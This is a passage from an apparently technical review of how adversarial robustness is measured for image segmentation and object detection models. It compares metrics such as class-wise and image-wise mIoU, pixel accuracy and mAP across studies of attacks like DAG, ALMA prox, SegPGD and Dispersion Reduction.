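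A strict threshold also treats very harmful attacks as failures. Erasing the pedestrian in the 100-pixel image fails, with an APSR of only 10%, and so does an attack that makes the model mislabel 98% of a street scene. Yet a successful attack could leave a fairly large pedestrian perfectly outlined, because 1% of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, enough for a region of 100 by 210.

There is some evidence that small classes survive better. When ALMA prox had made at least 99% of the pixels wrong in every Cityscapes image, the model's mIoU was 2.1%, more than twice the highest possible pixel accuracy of 1%. A class's IoU can't be higher than its recall, so the average recall per class was also at least 2.1%. This is possible only if the model still classified a larger share of pixels correctly in rare classes than in common ones. Rony and colleagues call mIoU's sensitivity to small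 regions a bias, but it is useful here because it shows which pixels the attack missed.

The average perturbation size can also mislead, because Rony and colleagues count every failed attack as a perturbation of 255/255. The FMN attack needed a median perturbation of only 1.97/255 on the Cityscapes model, but its average was 96.57/255. It failed on about 35% of the images, and those failures account for nearly all of the average. The median and the failure rate together describe such an attack much better.

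Croce and colleagues also compared their attacks with ALMA prox on 160 PASCAL VOC images, using ALMA prox's own standard for success. The attacks performed similarly on an ordinary model. On a robust model, with perturbations of up to 32/255, one component of SEA made at least 99% of the pixels wrong in every image, while ALMA prox failed to do so in 77% of them. ALMA prox's near-perfect results on ordinary models therefore don't show that it finds the smallest perturbation for a robust one.

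### Attacks with a target map

An output with nearly every pixel wrong often looks absurd, and Rony and colleagues note that a system could easily reject it. A targeted attack instead tries to produce a particular false segmentation map. For PASCAL VOC, they chose an all-background map, so a successful attack hides every object. Cityscapes has no background class, so they took the most common label at each position in the training images and smoothed the result to resemble a plausible street scene.

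If researchers compute mIoU against the attacker's map, as Yuan and colleagues did with their stripes, a high score means that the attack worked.

A targeted attack's score, which compares the model's output with the attacker's target, can be above zero before the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label every pixel of a 100-pixel image as road. On the clean image, the model labels 90 pixels as road and 10 as pedestrian, so 90% of the pixels already match the target. The mIoU against the target is 0.45, the mean of an IoU of 0.90 for road and zero for pedestrian. A targeted score is therefore hard to interpret without the clean image's score.

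If the attack succeeds completely, all 100 pixels match the target, but the global correct rate against the human labels is still 0.90. An evaluator who looked only at that rate would see a mild loss of accuracy and miss the attack's success.

mIoU against the target can also behave strangely when the target lacks a class. If the attack erases nine of the ten pedestrian pixels, road has an IoU of 0.99, but pedestrian still has zero because the model predicts one pedestrian pixel and the target contains none. mIoU is 0.495. If the last pixel disappears too, the pedestrian class is in neither map and its IoU is 0/0. Researchers who leave such classes out of the average get an mIoU of 1.00, so a single pixel has doubled the score.

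The effect is larger with more classes. PASCAL VOC has 21, including background. If an attack turned 99% of all pixels into background and left a few pixels of every other class, mIoU against an all-background target would be about 5%. The share of matching pixels is the better measure for a target like this, and Rony and colleagues use it.

Their 99% threshold is also much easier to reach for some targets than for others. On one ordinary PASCAL VOC model, a standard gradient attack needed a median perturbation of 80/255 to make 99% of the pixels wrong, but only 0.37/255 to turn 99% of them into background. Much of each image was already background, and an image that is more than 99% background would count as a success with no perturbation if the model labelled it correctly. On the Cityscapes model, ALMA prox needed a larger perturbation to produce the false street (a median of 1.15/255)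 than to make the pixels wrong (0.24/255).

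## How averaging hides the loss of small objects

The usual mIoU pools the pixels of each class over the whole test set before computing that class's IoU, so a large object counts for more than a small one of the same class. An attack that erases only the small objects may barely lower the score. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) tested whether this had made defended models look better than they are by attacking 22 adversarially trained models and averaging IoU in two ways.

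### Two birds and two averages

Let TPᵢₙ be the number of true positive pixels of class i in image n, and FPᵢₙ and FNᵢₙ the false positives and false negatives. With C classes and N images:

class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σᵢ [ Σₙ TPᵢₙ / Σₙ (TPᵢₙ + FPᵢₙ + FNᵢₙ) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/(N × C)) Σₙ Σᵢ [ TPᵢₙ / (TPᵢₙ + FPᵢₙ + FNᵢₙ) ]

The first is the usual mIoU. The second divides within each image and then averages.

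Suppose a test set has two images of birds. Under attack, the model outlines a 900-pixel bird perfectly in the first image but misses a 100-pixel bird in the second. Pooling the pixels from both images gives 900 true positives and 100 false negatives, so the bird class has an IoU of 0.90. Computed per image, the bird IoU is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.50. If the model had instead missed the large bird and outlined the small one perfectly, the pooled IoU would be 0.10, but the per-image average would still be 0.50.

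The background makes the loss even harder to see. If each image has 10,000 pixels and everything except the birds is background, erasing the small bird leaves a pixel accuracy of 99.5% and a class-wise mIoU of 0.95, but an image-wise mIoU of 0.75.

Real differences in size can be much larger. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows two cars from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs. The front wheel of one car covers about 600,000 pixels, while the whole of the other car covers about 1,000. Missing the smaller car entirely lowers a pooled IoU as much as missing one six-hundredth of the larger one's front wheel.

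Most images contain only a few of the 21 PASCAL VOC classes, and the image-wise formula gives 0/0 for a class that is in neither the label map nor the prediction. Halmosi and colleagues don't state how they handle such classes, but judging by their scores, they almost certainly leave them out of the average. If absent classes counted as 0, a perfectly segmented image of a bird against a background would score 2/21, or 9.5%, yet one model averages 77% on clean images. If absent classes counted as 1, an image with every pixel wrong would usually still score well above zero, yet several models score 0.00% under attack.

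The score also depends on how the average treats a class that the model predicts but that isn't in the image. Suppose the model segments the bird perfectly but marks a single background pixel as "cow". If the average covers only the labelled classes, as in Wang and colleagues' rule, the image scores almost 1.00. If "cow" counts as a third class with an IoU of zero, the image scores 0.67.

### Ten attacks on 22 models

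Halmosi and colleagues attacked the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012 and Cityscapes with a budget of 8/255. They used ten attacks. These were the four in the 2023 version of the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, ALMA prox, DAG with two step sizes, PDPGD and two new attacks. For each image, they kept the result with the fewest correct pixels to compute pixel accuracy, and the result with the lowest mIoU on that image to compute both kinds of mIoU. Image-wise mIoU is a plain average over images, so keeping the lowest mIoU for each image gives the lowest image-wise score that the ten attacks can produce, but not necessarily the lowest class-wise mIoU.

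Twelve of the models were trained on batches in which half the images were clean and half were perturbed. The ten attacks together left none of them with a pixel accuracy above 0.51% or an mIoU of either kind above 0.12%, so the choice of metric makes no difference for these models. Perturbations of about half a brightness step were enough to break them, compared with a quarter of a step for ordinary models.

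As in the earlier ensembles, individual attacks gave very different results. One of the twelve models, a DeepLabv3 model for Cityscapes, had an image-wise mIoU of 49.63% on clean images. One attack reduced it to 45.29% and another to 0.64%. Taking the worst result for each image gave an mIoU of 0.02%.

These results are also relevant to the 17.0% mIoU in the SegPGD paper, which Croce and colleagues doubted but couldn't check. Halmosi and colleagues trained SegPGD models with the published code and the same half-and-half batches, and the models' class-wise mIoU was at most 0.02% on either dataset. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, the 2024 version of the paper by Croce and colleagues, likewise describes earlier attempts at adversarial training for segmentation as weak or completely non-robust.

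The other ten models were trained only on perturbed images. Eight of them are PSPNet and DeepLabv3 models that Halmosi and colleagues trained. These eight keep some accuracy under attack but do badly on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained this way with SegPGD has a class-wise mIoU of 23.27% on clean images, compared with 68.87% for an ordinary PSPNet. The last two, which Halmosi and colleagues call SEA-AT-Tiny and SEA-AT-Small, are by Croce and colleagues. Both do nearly as well on clean images as ordinary models with the same architecture.

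### The same image-wise score for two very different models

On PASCAL VOC, the SegPGD-trained PSPNet (SegPGD-AT-100) and SEA-AT-Tiny have almost the same image-wise mIoU under attack, but their class-wise scores are far apart. The "objects only" rows leave out every pixel that the annotators labelled as background. All figures are percentages:

| Score | SEA-AT-Tiny, clean | SEA-AT-Tiny, attacked | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, attacked |
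|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 | 71.84 | 79.12 | 46.15 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 | 32.79 | 23.27 | 5.88 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 | 13.20 | 36.10 | 13.31 |
| Pixel accuracy, objects only | 86.39 | 52.99 | 38.46 | 9.06 |
| Class-wise mIoU, objects only | 79.68 | 43.14 | 23.59 | 4.98 |
| Image-wise mIoU, objects only | 42.29 | 7.31 | 13.55 | 3.59 |

Halmosi and colleagues suggest that SEA-AT-Tiny has learned to preserve large objects at the expense of small ones. A few surviving large objects would keep the pooled IoU fairly high, while images with small objects would lower the image-wise average. They support this with two example images in which the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large one, especially in the output of SEA-AT-Tiny. The histograms of mIoU per image also look very similar for the PSPNet and SEA-AT-Small, although their class-wise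 scores differ about as much as those in the table.

Which of the two models in the table loses more of its clean score depends on whether mIoU is class-wise or image-wise. SEA-AT-Tiny loses 55% of its class-wise mIoU, and the PSPNet loses 75%. SEA-AT-Tiny loses 82% of its image-wise mIoU, and the PSPNet loses 63%.

### A background that fills three quarters of the pixels

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74%. Its IoU would be 74% for background and zero for the other 20 classes, giving a class-wise mIoU of 74%/21, or 3.5%. But if mIoU is calculated for a single image with one kind of object, it averages only two classes, so the model would score 37% on an image that is 74% background.

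The PSPNet scores about the same on clean images (36.10%). It is a little better than a model that predicts only background, because it gets 38% of the object pixels right, but background clearly contributes a large part of its image-wise score.

This also explains why the PSPNet's image-wise mIoU is higher than its class-wise mIoU. Wang and colleagues point out that an image-wise average gives more weight to classes that appear in many images, and background appears in nearly all of them. Without the background pixels, the two models are no longer nearly tied. SEA-AT-Tiny has an image-wise mIoU of 7.31% under attack, about twice the PSPNet's 3.59%, and it still classifies more than half of the object pixels correctly, compared with 9% for the PSPNet.

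### What else could produce the gap

The two models differ in more than their training attack. SEA-AT-Tiny also has a newer architecture, more training images and an already robust starting point. Its clean class-wise mIoU is three times the PSPNet's, so part of the gap under attack already exists on clean images.

How the researchers chose the worst result for each image doesn't explain the gap. The single attack that lowered SEA-AT-Tiny's scores most left a class-wise mIoU of 33.88% and an image-wise mIoU of 13.78%, nearly the same as all ten attacks together.

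The scores under the weakest attacks are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. One of these attacks reduced SEA-AT-Tiny's pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and its class-wise mIoU from 72.09% to 69.07%, but cut its image-wise mIoU from 74.07% to 20.02%. So 54 points of the model's 61-point loss in image-wise mIoU can occur while pixel accuracy falls by less than half a point.

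Lost objects alone can hardly account for this, whatever their size. If an attack erases the only object in an image and leaves the background intact, the image still scores about 50%. If it erases two kinds of object, the image scores about 33%. An attack would have to erase four kinds of object in a typical image to bring the average down to 20% this way, and most PASCAL VOC images don't contain that many.

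Stray pixels are one possible explanation. Suppose an image contains only a bird and background, and the model labels every pixel correctly except eight, each assigned to a different wrong class. If falsely predicted classes count as zero, the image scores about 2/10, or 20%.

The clean scores in the table suggest that false classes do count. Removing the background pixels can't lower any object's IoU, because it only removes false positives. In an image with one kind of object, the full score is the mean of the object's IoU and the background's IoU, and the background's is at most 100%. If only labelled classes counted, SEA-AT-Tiny's score for objects would therefore be at least 2 × 74.07 − 100, or about 48%. This minimum would be higher with more kinds of object per image. The reported score is 42.29%, so the average must include zeros, and their most likely source is the background class.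 The model still labels some object pixels as background, which gives that class an IoU of zero. This zero seems to have stayed in the average, although Halmosi and colleagues say they left the background's IoU out.

The evaluation code may also have treated clean and attacked images differently for this family of models. The PSPNet shows no such jump. Under the weakest attack, its pixel accuracy fell from 79.12% to 76.71% and its image-wise mIoU from 36.10% to 32.35%.

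So the near-tie at 13% is weak evidence that the two models lose the same kinds of object. The pictures of birds show that attacks can erase small objects and spare large ones, but the gap of almost 20 points between SEA-AT-Tiny's two scores probably doesn't measure how often that happens. Scores by object size would be the most direct test, but Halmosi and colleagues did not report them, and they tested the SEA-AT models only on PASCAL VOC.

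### Pooling and class weights

Image-wise mIoU differs from class-wise mIoU in two ways. It doesn't pool pixels across images, and it gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. Wang and colleagues define a third average that differs from class-wise mIoU only in not pooling pixels across images. They compute a class's IoU in each image that contains the class, average those values, and then average over classes. Background still counts as one class of 21, but a small bird in one image counts as much as a large bird in another. If SEA-AT-Tiny scored much lower by this average than by class-wise mIoU, that would be better evidence of a bias towards large objects than a gap between class-wise and image-wise mIoU.

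The choice of average matters less on clean images. Wang and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on a range of datasets, and the networks ranked nearly the same by all three averages. On PASCAL Context, a dataset with more detailed labels, the networks scored between 46.00% and 60.17% by the third average, but every network scored 0% on the worst 1% of images in each class. Some objects are therefore missing from the output before any attack, so a score for the worst images under attack needs to be compared with the clean score.

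Averaging by image doesn't help if both birds are in the same picture, because their pixels go into one ratio. The bird IoU is then 0.90 by any of the three averages. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute an IoU for each object if the annotators outlined objects separately. A segmentation model doesn't assign its false positives to particular objects, so the researchers divide them in proportion to the objects' sizes. If the model also labelled 50 background pixels as bird, the large bird would get 45 of them and the small one five. The large bird's IoU would be 900/945, or 0.95, and the small, erased bird's would be zero, for an average of 0.48.

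### Is mIoU biased towards small regions or against them?

Rony and colleagues say mIoU is biased towards small regions, while Halmosi and colleagues object that it neglects small objects. Both are right, because the first claim is about differences between classes and the second is about differences within a class.

Every class has the same weight in class-wise mIoU, however few pixels it covers. If the 100-pixel bird is the only bird in a PASCAL VOC test set, erasing it reduces the bird IoU from 1 to 0 and mIoU by 1/21, or 4.8 percentage points. But every pixel within a class has the same weight, so if the test set also contains the 900-pixel bird, erasing the small one reduces the bird IoU only to 0.90 and mIoU by about 0.5 points. Pixel accuracy falls by the same small amount in both cases if the test sets are the same size.

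Erasing every distant pedestrian in a set of street scenes may hardly change class-wise mIoU if enough pedestrians are close to the camera. The attack pixel success rate, which Rony and colleagues prefer, doesn't solve this problem, because it gives every pixel the same weight regardless of class.

### Later studies

Several later papers use mIoU without a separate score for individual images. The benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares defended models by mIoU and mean accuracy per class. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports mIoU and the attack pixel success rate. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses PSPNet and DeepLabv3, with the same two datasets and 8/255 budget as Halmosi and colleagues, and lists mIoU as its metric.

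*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) instead defines worst-case performance for a single image, as the lowest pixel accuracy or mIoU that an attacker can reach on it within the budget. With this definition, a large bird segmented well in one image can't make up for a small bird that the model misses in another.

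## One perturbation scored on several tasks

A perturbation that makes a classifier err may also cause errors in a detector's boxes and a segmentation model's map, because many of these models process images with similar networks. Researchers who test this report top-1 accuracy for the classifier, mAP for the detector and mIoU for the segmentation model. Because the metrics differ, comparing one attack's effect across tasks is much harder than comparing two attacks on the same model.

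### Detectors and segmentation networks under DAG

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack that later studies used for comparison. DAG picks a random wrong class for every object pixel or candidate box, then changes the image in small steps until the model classifies none of them correctly. It has no fixed perturbation budget, but the root mean square change was less than one brightness level per pixel.

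The researchers attacked FCN, a segmentation network, on 736 PASCAL VOC images and the detector Faster R-CNN on 4,952. Both can run on different image networks, here the older AlexNet and ZFNet or the deeper VGG. All scores are percentages:

| Model | Score | Clean | Attacked | Perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
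| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | mAP | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, more training data | mAP | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | mAP | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, more training data | mAP | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The remaining 4% of mIoU probably comes almost entirely from the background class, which the researchers left out of the attack for simplicity. An IoU of about 85% for background and zero for the other 20 classes gives an mIoU of 4%. If so, and if background fills the usual 74% of the pixels, the global correct rate would still have been above 60%.

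Perturbations transferred well between detectors of the same design. Those computed on the ZFNet detector with more training data lowered the other ZFNet detector's mAP from 58.70% to 13.14%. Shared training data may explain part of this drop, because the larger training set included the smaller one, and mAP fell only to 30.41% when Xie and colleagues used a ZFNet detector trained on entirely different images. Perturbations had much less effect on a detector of a different design. Those computed on the ZFNet detector with less training data lowered the VGG detector's mAP from 69.14% to 66.01%.

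For transfer between tasks, the researchers tested both kinds of model on the same 687 images. Each row shows where the perturbation came from:

| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet (mAP) | Faster R-CNN, VGG (mAP) | FCN, AlexNet (mIoU) | FCN, VGG (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
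| FCN, AlexNet | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| FCN, VGG | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |
| Sum of all four | 5.05 | 5.89 | 4.51 | 5.09 |

The VGG detector's mAP fell by 12.6 points under the perturbation from the VGG segmentation network, but by only 2.3 points under the one from the other detector. The two drops are comparable because they use the same detector and metric. Sharing an image network therefore mattered more here than sharing a task.

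It is less clear whether perturbations transfer better from segmentation to detection or the other way. The VGG detector lost 12.6 points of mAP and the VGG segmentation network lost 11.8 points of mIoU, so the attack on the detector looks slightly stronger. The relative drops, 18% and 22%, reverse that order. Guo and colleagues suggest dividing by the damage on the source model, but the order still depends on whether the drops are absolute or relative. With absolute drops, the ratio is 0.25 from segmentation to detection and 0.19 in the other direction. With relative drops, it is 0.20 and 0.24.

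### What the shuffled perturbation rules out

In the control, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows, columns or both of each perturbation and added the result to the original image. They did this three times and averaged the scores. Shuffling preserves the perturbation's values, and therefore its largest change and average size, but destroys its pattern. The real perturbation lowered the VGG segmentation network's score by 61.40 points, while the shuffled one lowered it by 0.02.

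This shows that not every change of that size ruins the models. It also makes a fault in the test unlikely, because an error in how the software handled altered images would probably have lowered both scores.

The control doesn't show which property of the pattern matters, because shuffling destroys both the perturbation's shapes and its fit to the particular image. Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, found that a perturbation needn't fit the image to work. They computed a single striped pattern on a segmentation model and added it to every test image, which reduced a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 69.2% to 31.6%.

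Shapes can also cause errors without any optimisation. In another test, on a defended classifier, Li and colleagues compared their optimised pattern with random stripes of the same strength. The stripes raised the error rate by 14.0 points and the optimised pattern raised it by 24.6. Shuffled pixels would probably have raised it less than the stripes did, so using them as the comparison would have made the optimisation look more important than it was.

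### From ordinary classifiers to Google's services

An attacker using DAG has to know the task, because DAG works by giving pixels or boxes the wrong class. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) proposed Dispersion Reduction, an attack that doesn't require knowing the task. It changes an image to make the values in one internal layer of an ordinary classifier as uniform as possible. The researchers compare this to lowering the contrast of a picture until nothing in it stands out. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

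The paper first compares attacks on different layers, using 1,000 ImageNet images. With ResNet-152 as the source, attacking a middle layer did more damage to both classifiers tested, but attacking a deep layer did more damage to both detectors. The middle-layer attack reduced the classifier Inception-v3's accuracy to 25.8% and the detector RetinaNet's mAP to 29.5%, while the deep-layer attack reduced them to 28.4% and 20.5%, respectively. The ranking of two attacks can therefore depend on the task, although the paper concludes that middle layers are better for both tasks.

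A longer version of the work, by Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, added more detectors and segmentation models. These are the scores, in per cent, for perturbations computed on a VGG-16 classifier:

| Model | Score | 5,000 ImageNet images (clean = 100) | COCO images (no clean score given) |
|---|---|---|---|
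| YOLOv3 | mAP | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| RetinaNet | mAP | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| SSD | mAP | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | mAP | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepLabv3 | mIoU | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FCN | mIoU | 12.4 | 12.9 |

The ImageNet column uses each model's own clean predictions as the reference because the images had no suitable human labels. The COCO column uses human labels, so readers can't calculate the drop without the clean scores, which are missing.

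Across COCO and PASCAL VOC, Lu and colleagues report an average mAP of 12.8% under their attack, Dispersion Reduction, which is 3.9 points lower than under the best earlier attack. But the earlier attack's average includes runs with 20 steps as well as 100, while Dispersion Reduction always had 100. If only the 100-step runs count, the lead shrinks to 1.9 points for mAP, and from 5.9 points to 3.3 for mIoU.

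Jia and colleagues also tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. Here too Google's output on the clean images was the reference, so every clean score is 100% by construction. These are the results for perturbations from VGG-16:

| Google service | Score | Clean | Dispersion Reduction | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | top-1 accuracy | 100 | 23 | 39 |
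| Objects | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 100 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Adult content | share flagged | 100 | 35 | 57 |
| Text location | AP at IoU 0.5 | 100 | 20.9 | 29.9 |
| Text recognition | share of words correct | 100 | 4.1 | 15.9 |

The "baseline" row in the paper's table gives the best published results of other systems, such as 73.2% for objects. These are lower than Google's clean scores, so subtracting from them would give a fall of 40 points for objects instead of 67.

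Each service processed only 100 images, because Google charges for queries. The 23% for image labels therefore has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The results are also several years old, so they are weak evidence of how Google's current models would perform.

Text recognition has the lowest score, but it isn't necessarily the most fragile service, because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Google read "STOP" on the clean image and "STO)" on the attacked one. Top-1 accuracy is similarly strict with image labels. In another example, the top label changed from "barn owl" to "vertebrate", which counts as an error even though it is vaguer but still true.

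### Newer models and a common target

Recent studies have moved on to vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) attacks CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, along with a detector and a segmentation model built on it. Xie and colleagues added up perturbations from several networks. The newer attack also weights them, because a change that strengthens the attack on one task can weaken it on another.

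The attack in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tries to turn one object into another of the attacker's choice in captions, region labels, object locations and detections at once. As with other mislabelling attacks, mAP is a poor measure of success. The share of images on which all four outputs match the attacker's chosen object would be a better measure and would mean the same thing for every task.

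Attacks still seem to transfer much better between models that share an image network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies models that compare two aerial or satellite images and label what has changed. Attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the model they were computed for, but only 4.43% of the time on average on other models. The highest rate on another model was 26.59%, between two models that use the same type of image network. This test covers only one task, but the result agrees with what Xie and colleagues found between tasks.

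### What a 30-point fall means

If top-1 accuracy falls by 30 points, 30 more images in every 100 are misclassified. If mIoU falls by 30 points on PASCAL VOC, a previously perfect model might have dropped to zero IoU on about six of the 21 classes, or it might segment every class less accurately. A 30-point fall in mAP could come from missed objects, false detections or slightly misplaced boxes.

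The scores also have different floors. A model that has learned nothing about the images can still score well on some metrics:

| Metric | Useless model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, 1,000 balanced classes | guesses at random | 0.1% |
| mAP | reports no objects | 0% |
| Global correct rate, PASCAL VOC | labels every pixel "background" | 74% |
| Class-wise mIoU, PASCAL VOC | labels every pixel "background" | about 3.5% |

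Suppose an attack makes a segmentation model label every pixel as background. The ordinary PASCAL VOC model that Croce and colleagues tested had a global correct rate of 93.4% and an mIoU of 77.2% on clean images. The attack would lower the first score by 19 points and the second by 74, although both are computed from the same output. If an attack made a detector stop reporting objects, its mAP would fall to zero.

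Even if a segmentation model were perfect, an attack that made it label every object in PASCAL VOC as background would lower its global correct rate by only 26 points. A 30-point fall would mean that the attack had also made the model mislabel some of the background.

### Dividing by the clean score

The relative drop corrects for different starting scores. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the sum of all four perturbations lowered the VGG detector's score by 63 points and the AlexNet segmentation network's by only 31, but the segmentation network had started much lower. The relative drops, 91% and 87%, better reflect that both models had almost stopped working.

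Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, provide a harder test. They used one attack method and a budget of 16/255 on three tasks, again computing the perturbations on a VGG-16 classifier:

| Model | Score | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, classifier | top-1 accuracy | 95.3% | 5.1% | 90.2 points | 95% |
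| RetinaNet, detector | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 53.78% | 5.16% | 48.6 points | 90% |
| SegNet, segmentation | global correct rate | 79.70% | 32.59% | 47.1 points | 59% |

The detector and the segmentation model have nearly the same absolute drop. The segmentation model's relative drop is much smaller, but this could easily overstate how well it withstood the attack. SegNet's test images are street scenes, and if one class, such as road, covered 30% of the pixels, a model that labelled everything as road would score 30%. SegNet's 32.59% would then be barely better than that. Naseer and colleagues don't report how common each class is, so we can't tell from the table whether this is the case.

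The three test sets also contain different images. Some of the difference between the rows may come from the photographs rather than the tasks.

### Measuring the drop against a useless model

An obvious correction is to measure how much of its advantage over a useless model the attacked model has lost:

adjusted drop = (clean − attacked) / (clean − useless)

The adjusted drop is 0% if the attack changes nothing and 100% if the attacked model scores the same as the useless one. For the attack that turns everything into background, it is 100% by both segmentation metrics, as it should be. The adjusted drop is equal to the relative drop for mAP and almost equal to it for top-1 accuracy with 1,000 classes.

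But the two segmentation metrics agree only in that special case. At a budget of 8/255, the 2023 ensemble of Croce and colleagues lowered the global correct rate of one of their robust PASCAL VOC models from 92.7% to 71.2%, and its mIoU from 75.2% to 37.0%. The adjusted drop is 115% for global correct rate and 53% for mIoU. On the same images, the attacked model therefore falls below the baseline in global correct rate but keeps almost half of its advantage over the baseline in mIoU.

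The mIoU figure is more sensible here, because the model still finds a good share of the objects and an all-background map contains none. But the adjusted drop depends on what we choose to count as a useless model. If we chose one that picks one of the 21 classes at random for each pixel, its global correct rate would be 4.8%, and the adjusted drop in global correct rate would be 24% instead of 115%.

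The score also depends on the test set. Jia and colleagues tested Google's adult-content filter only on pornographic images, so a useless filter that flags every picture would have scored 100%, the same as Google's.

### Subtracting the effect of noise

Researchers can also compare the attack with random noise of the same size, as Chen and colleagues did for detectors. This helps show what caused a drop in score, but it doesn't put different tasks on a common scale. The shuffled perturbations of Xie and colleagues had almost no effect on any model, so subtracting their effect leaves drops in mAP and mIoU as hard to compare as before.

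Subtracting the effect of noise can introduce a new distortion. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of both a detector and a segmentation model from 60% to 20%, while noise lowers the detector's score to 55% and the segmentation model's to 35%. The attack's extra effect is then 35 points on the detector and 15 on the segmentation model. The segmentation model would look more robust to the attack only because noise lowers its score more.

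The result also depends on which noise is used as the control. Li and colleagues found that random stripes can do more than half the damage of an optimised pattern. A researcher who used stripes as the control would attribute much less of the drop to the attack than one who used shuffled pixels, even if both controls had the same maximum change per pixel.

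## Do the metrics agree across 137 models?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that the metrics for each task correlate strongly across 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. It therefore used only mIoU for segmentation and only mAP for detection.

### The models and the attacks

The benchmark consists of 2,052 evaluations of segmentation models and 4,087 of detectors. Many of these evaluations test fog, blur or noise instead of attacks. The segmentation datasets are ADE20K, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ACDC, a set of street scenes photographed at night and in bad weather. Nearly all the detection results are for COCO, because the researchers found only two detectors trained on PASCAL VOC.

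The total of 76 segmentation models counts a network once for each dataset it was trained on, so there are fewer than 76 different designs. The paper lists about 25 networks each for ADE20K and Cityscapes and 20 for PASCAL VOC, so a plot for one dataset has only about 20 to 25 points.

The researchers attacked the segmentation models with PGD, the standard gradient attack, and with SegPGD and CosPGD, which are adapted to per-pixel predictions. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. In a second series, they limited the L2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared brightness changes.

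For detectors, the researchers used PGD and BIM, again with 20 steps and 8/255. The two attacks are nearly the same, except that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a randomly perturbed one. Unlike DAG or TOG, neither was designed for detectors. The researchers chose them because both work on every architecture without changes. They acknowledge that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors, but argue that this doesn't matter much because they only want to compare detectors with each other.

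That argument holds only if the generic attacks come about equally close to the worst case on every detector. If they work well on one design and badly on another, the ranking will be wrong too.

### The Reliability Measure

The benchmark summarises each model's results under attack with the Reliability Measure (ReM), the lowest score under any of the attacks tested:

ReM = minₐ S(a, ε, T)

S is mIoU or mAP against human labels, a is the attack, ε is the perturbation budget and T is the number of steps. The measure's name includes ε and T so readers can see that ReM at 8/255 and 20 steps isn't comparable with ReM at 2/255 and 40 steps.

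Suppose three attacks leave one model with mIoUs of 30%, 20% and 1%, and another with 12% each time. The first model has the higher average (17% compared with 12%), but an attacker who can run all three would choose the third against it. ReM is 1% for the first model and 12% for the second. The researchers say their findings stay the same when they use averages instead.

ReM takes the minimum of scores computed over the whole test set. AutoAttack and the Segmentation Ensemble Attack take the worst result for each image, so they can produce a lower score from the same attacks.

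Adding an attack can lower a model's ReM but never raise it, so ReM is comparable only between models tested with the same attacks. The ReM of Mask2Former, a segmentation network, comes from PGD alone because SegPGD and CosPGD need an error value for every pixel, which Mask2Former's code doesn't provide. Most other models were also tested with these two stronger attacks.

With 20 steps of PGD, Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the other networks. The researchers checked this on ADE20K with 40 steps and a budget of only 2/255. Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35%, while the mIoU of a small version of SegFormer was 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack". Since any perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, the tested network's true worst-case mIoU at 8/255 is at most 0.35%.

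This conclusion is in the appendix. The main text still cites Mask2Former's "higher robustness" compared with the larger InternImage networks as evidence that size doesn't guarantee reliability. The example also weakens the case for using generic attacks on detectors, because the choice of attack changed which of two models looked better.

### When almost every model scores zero

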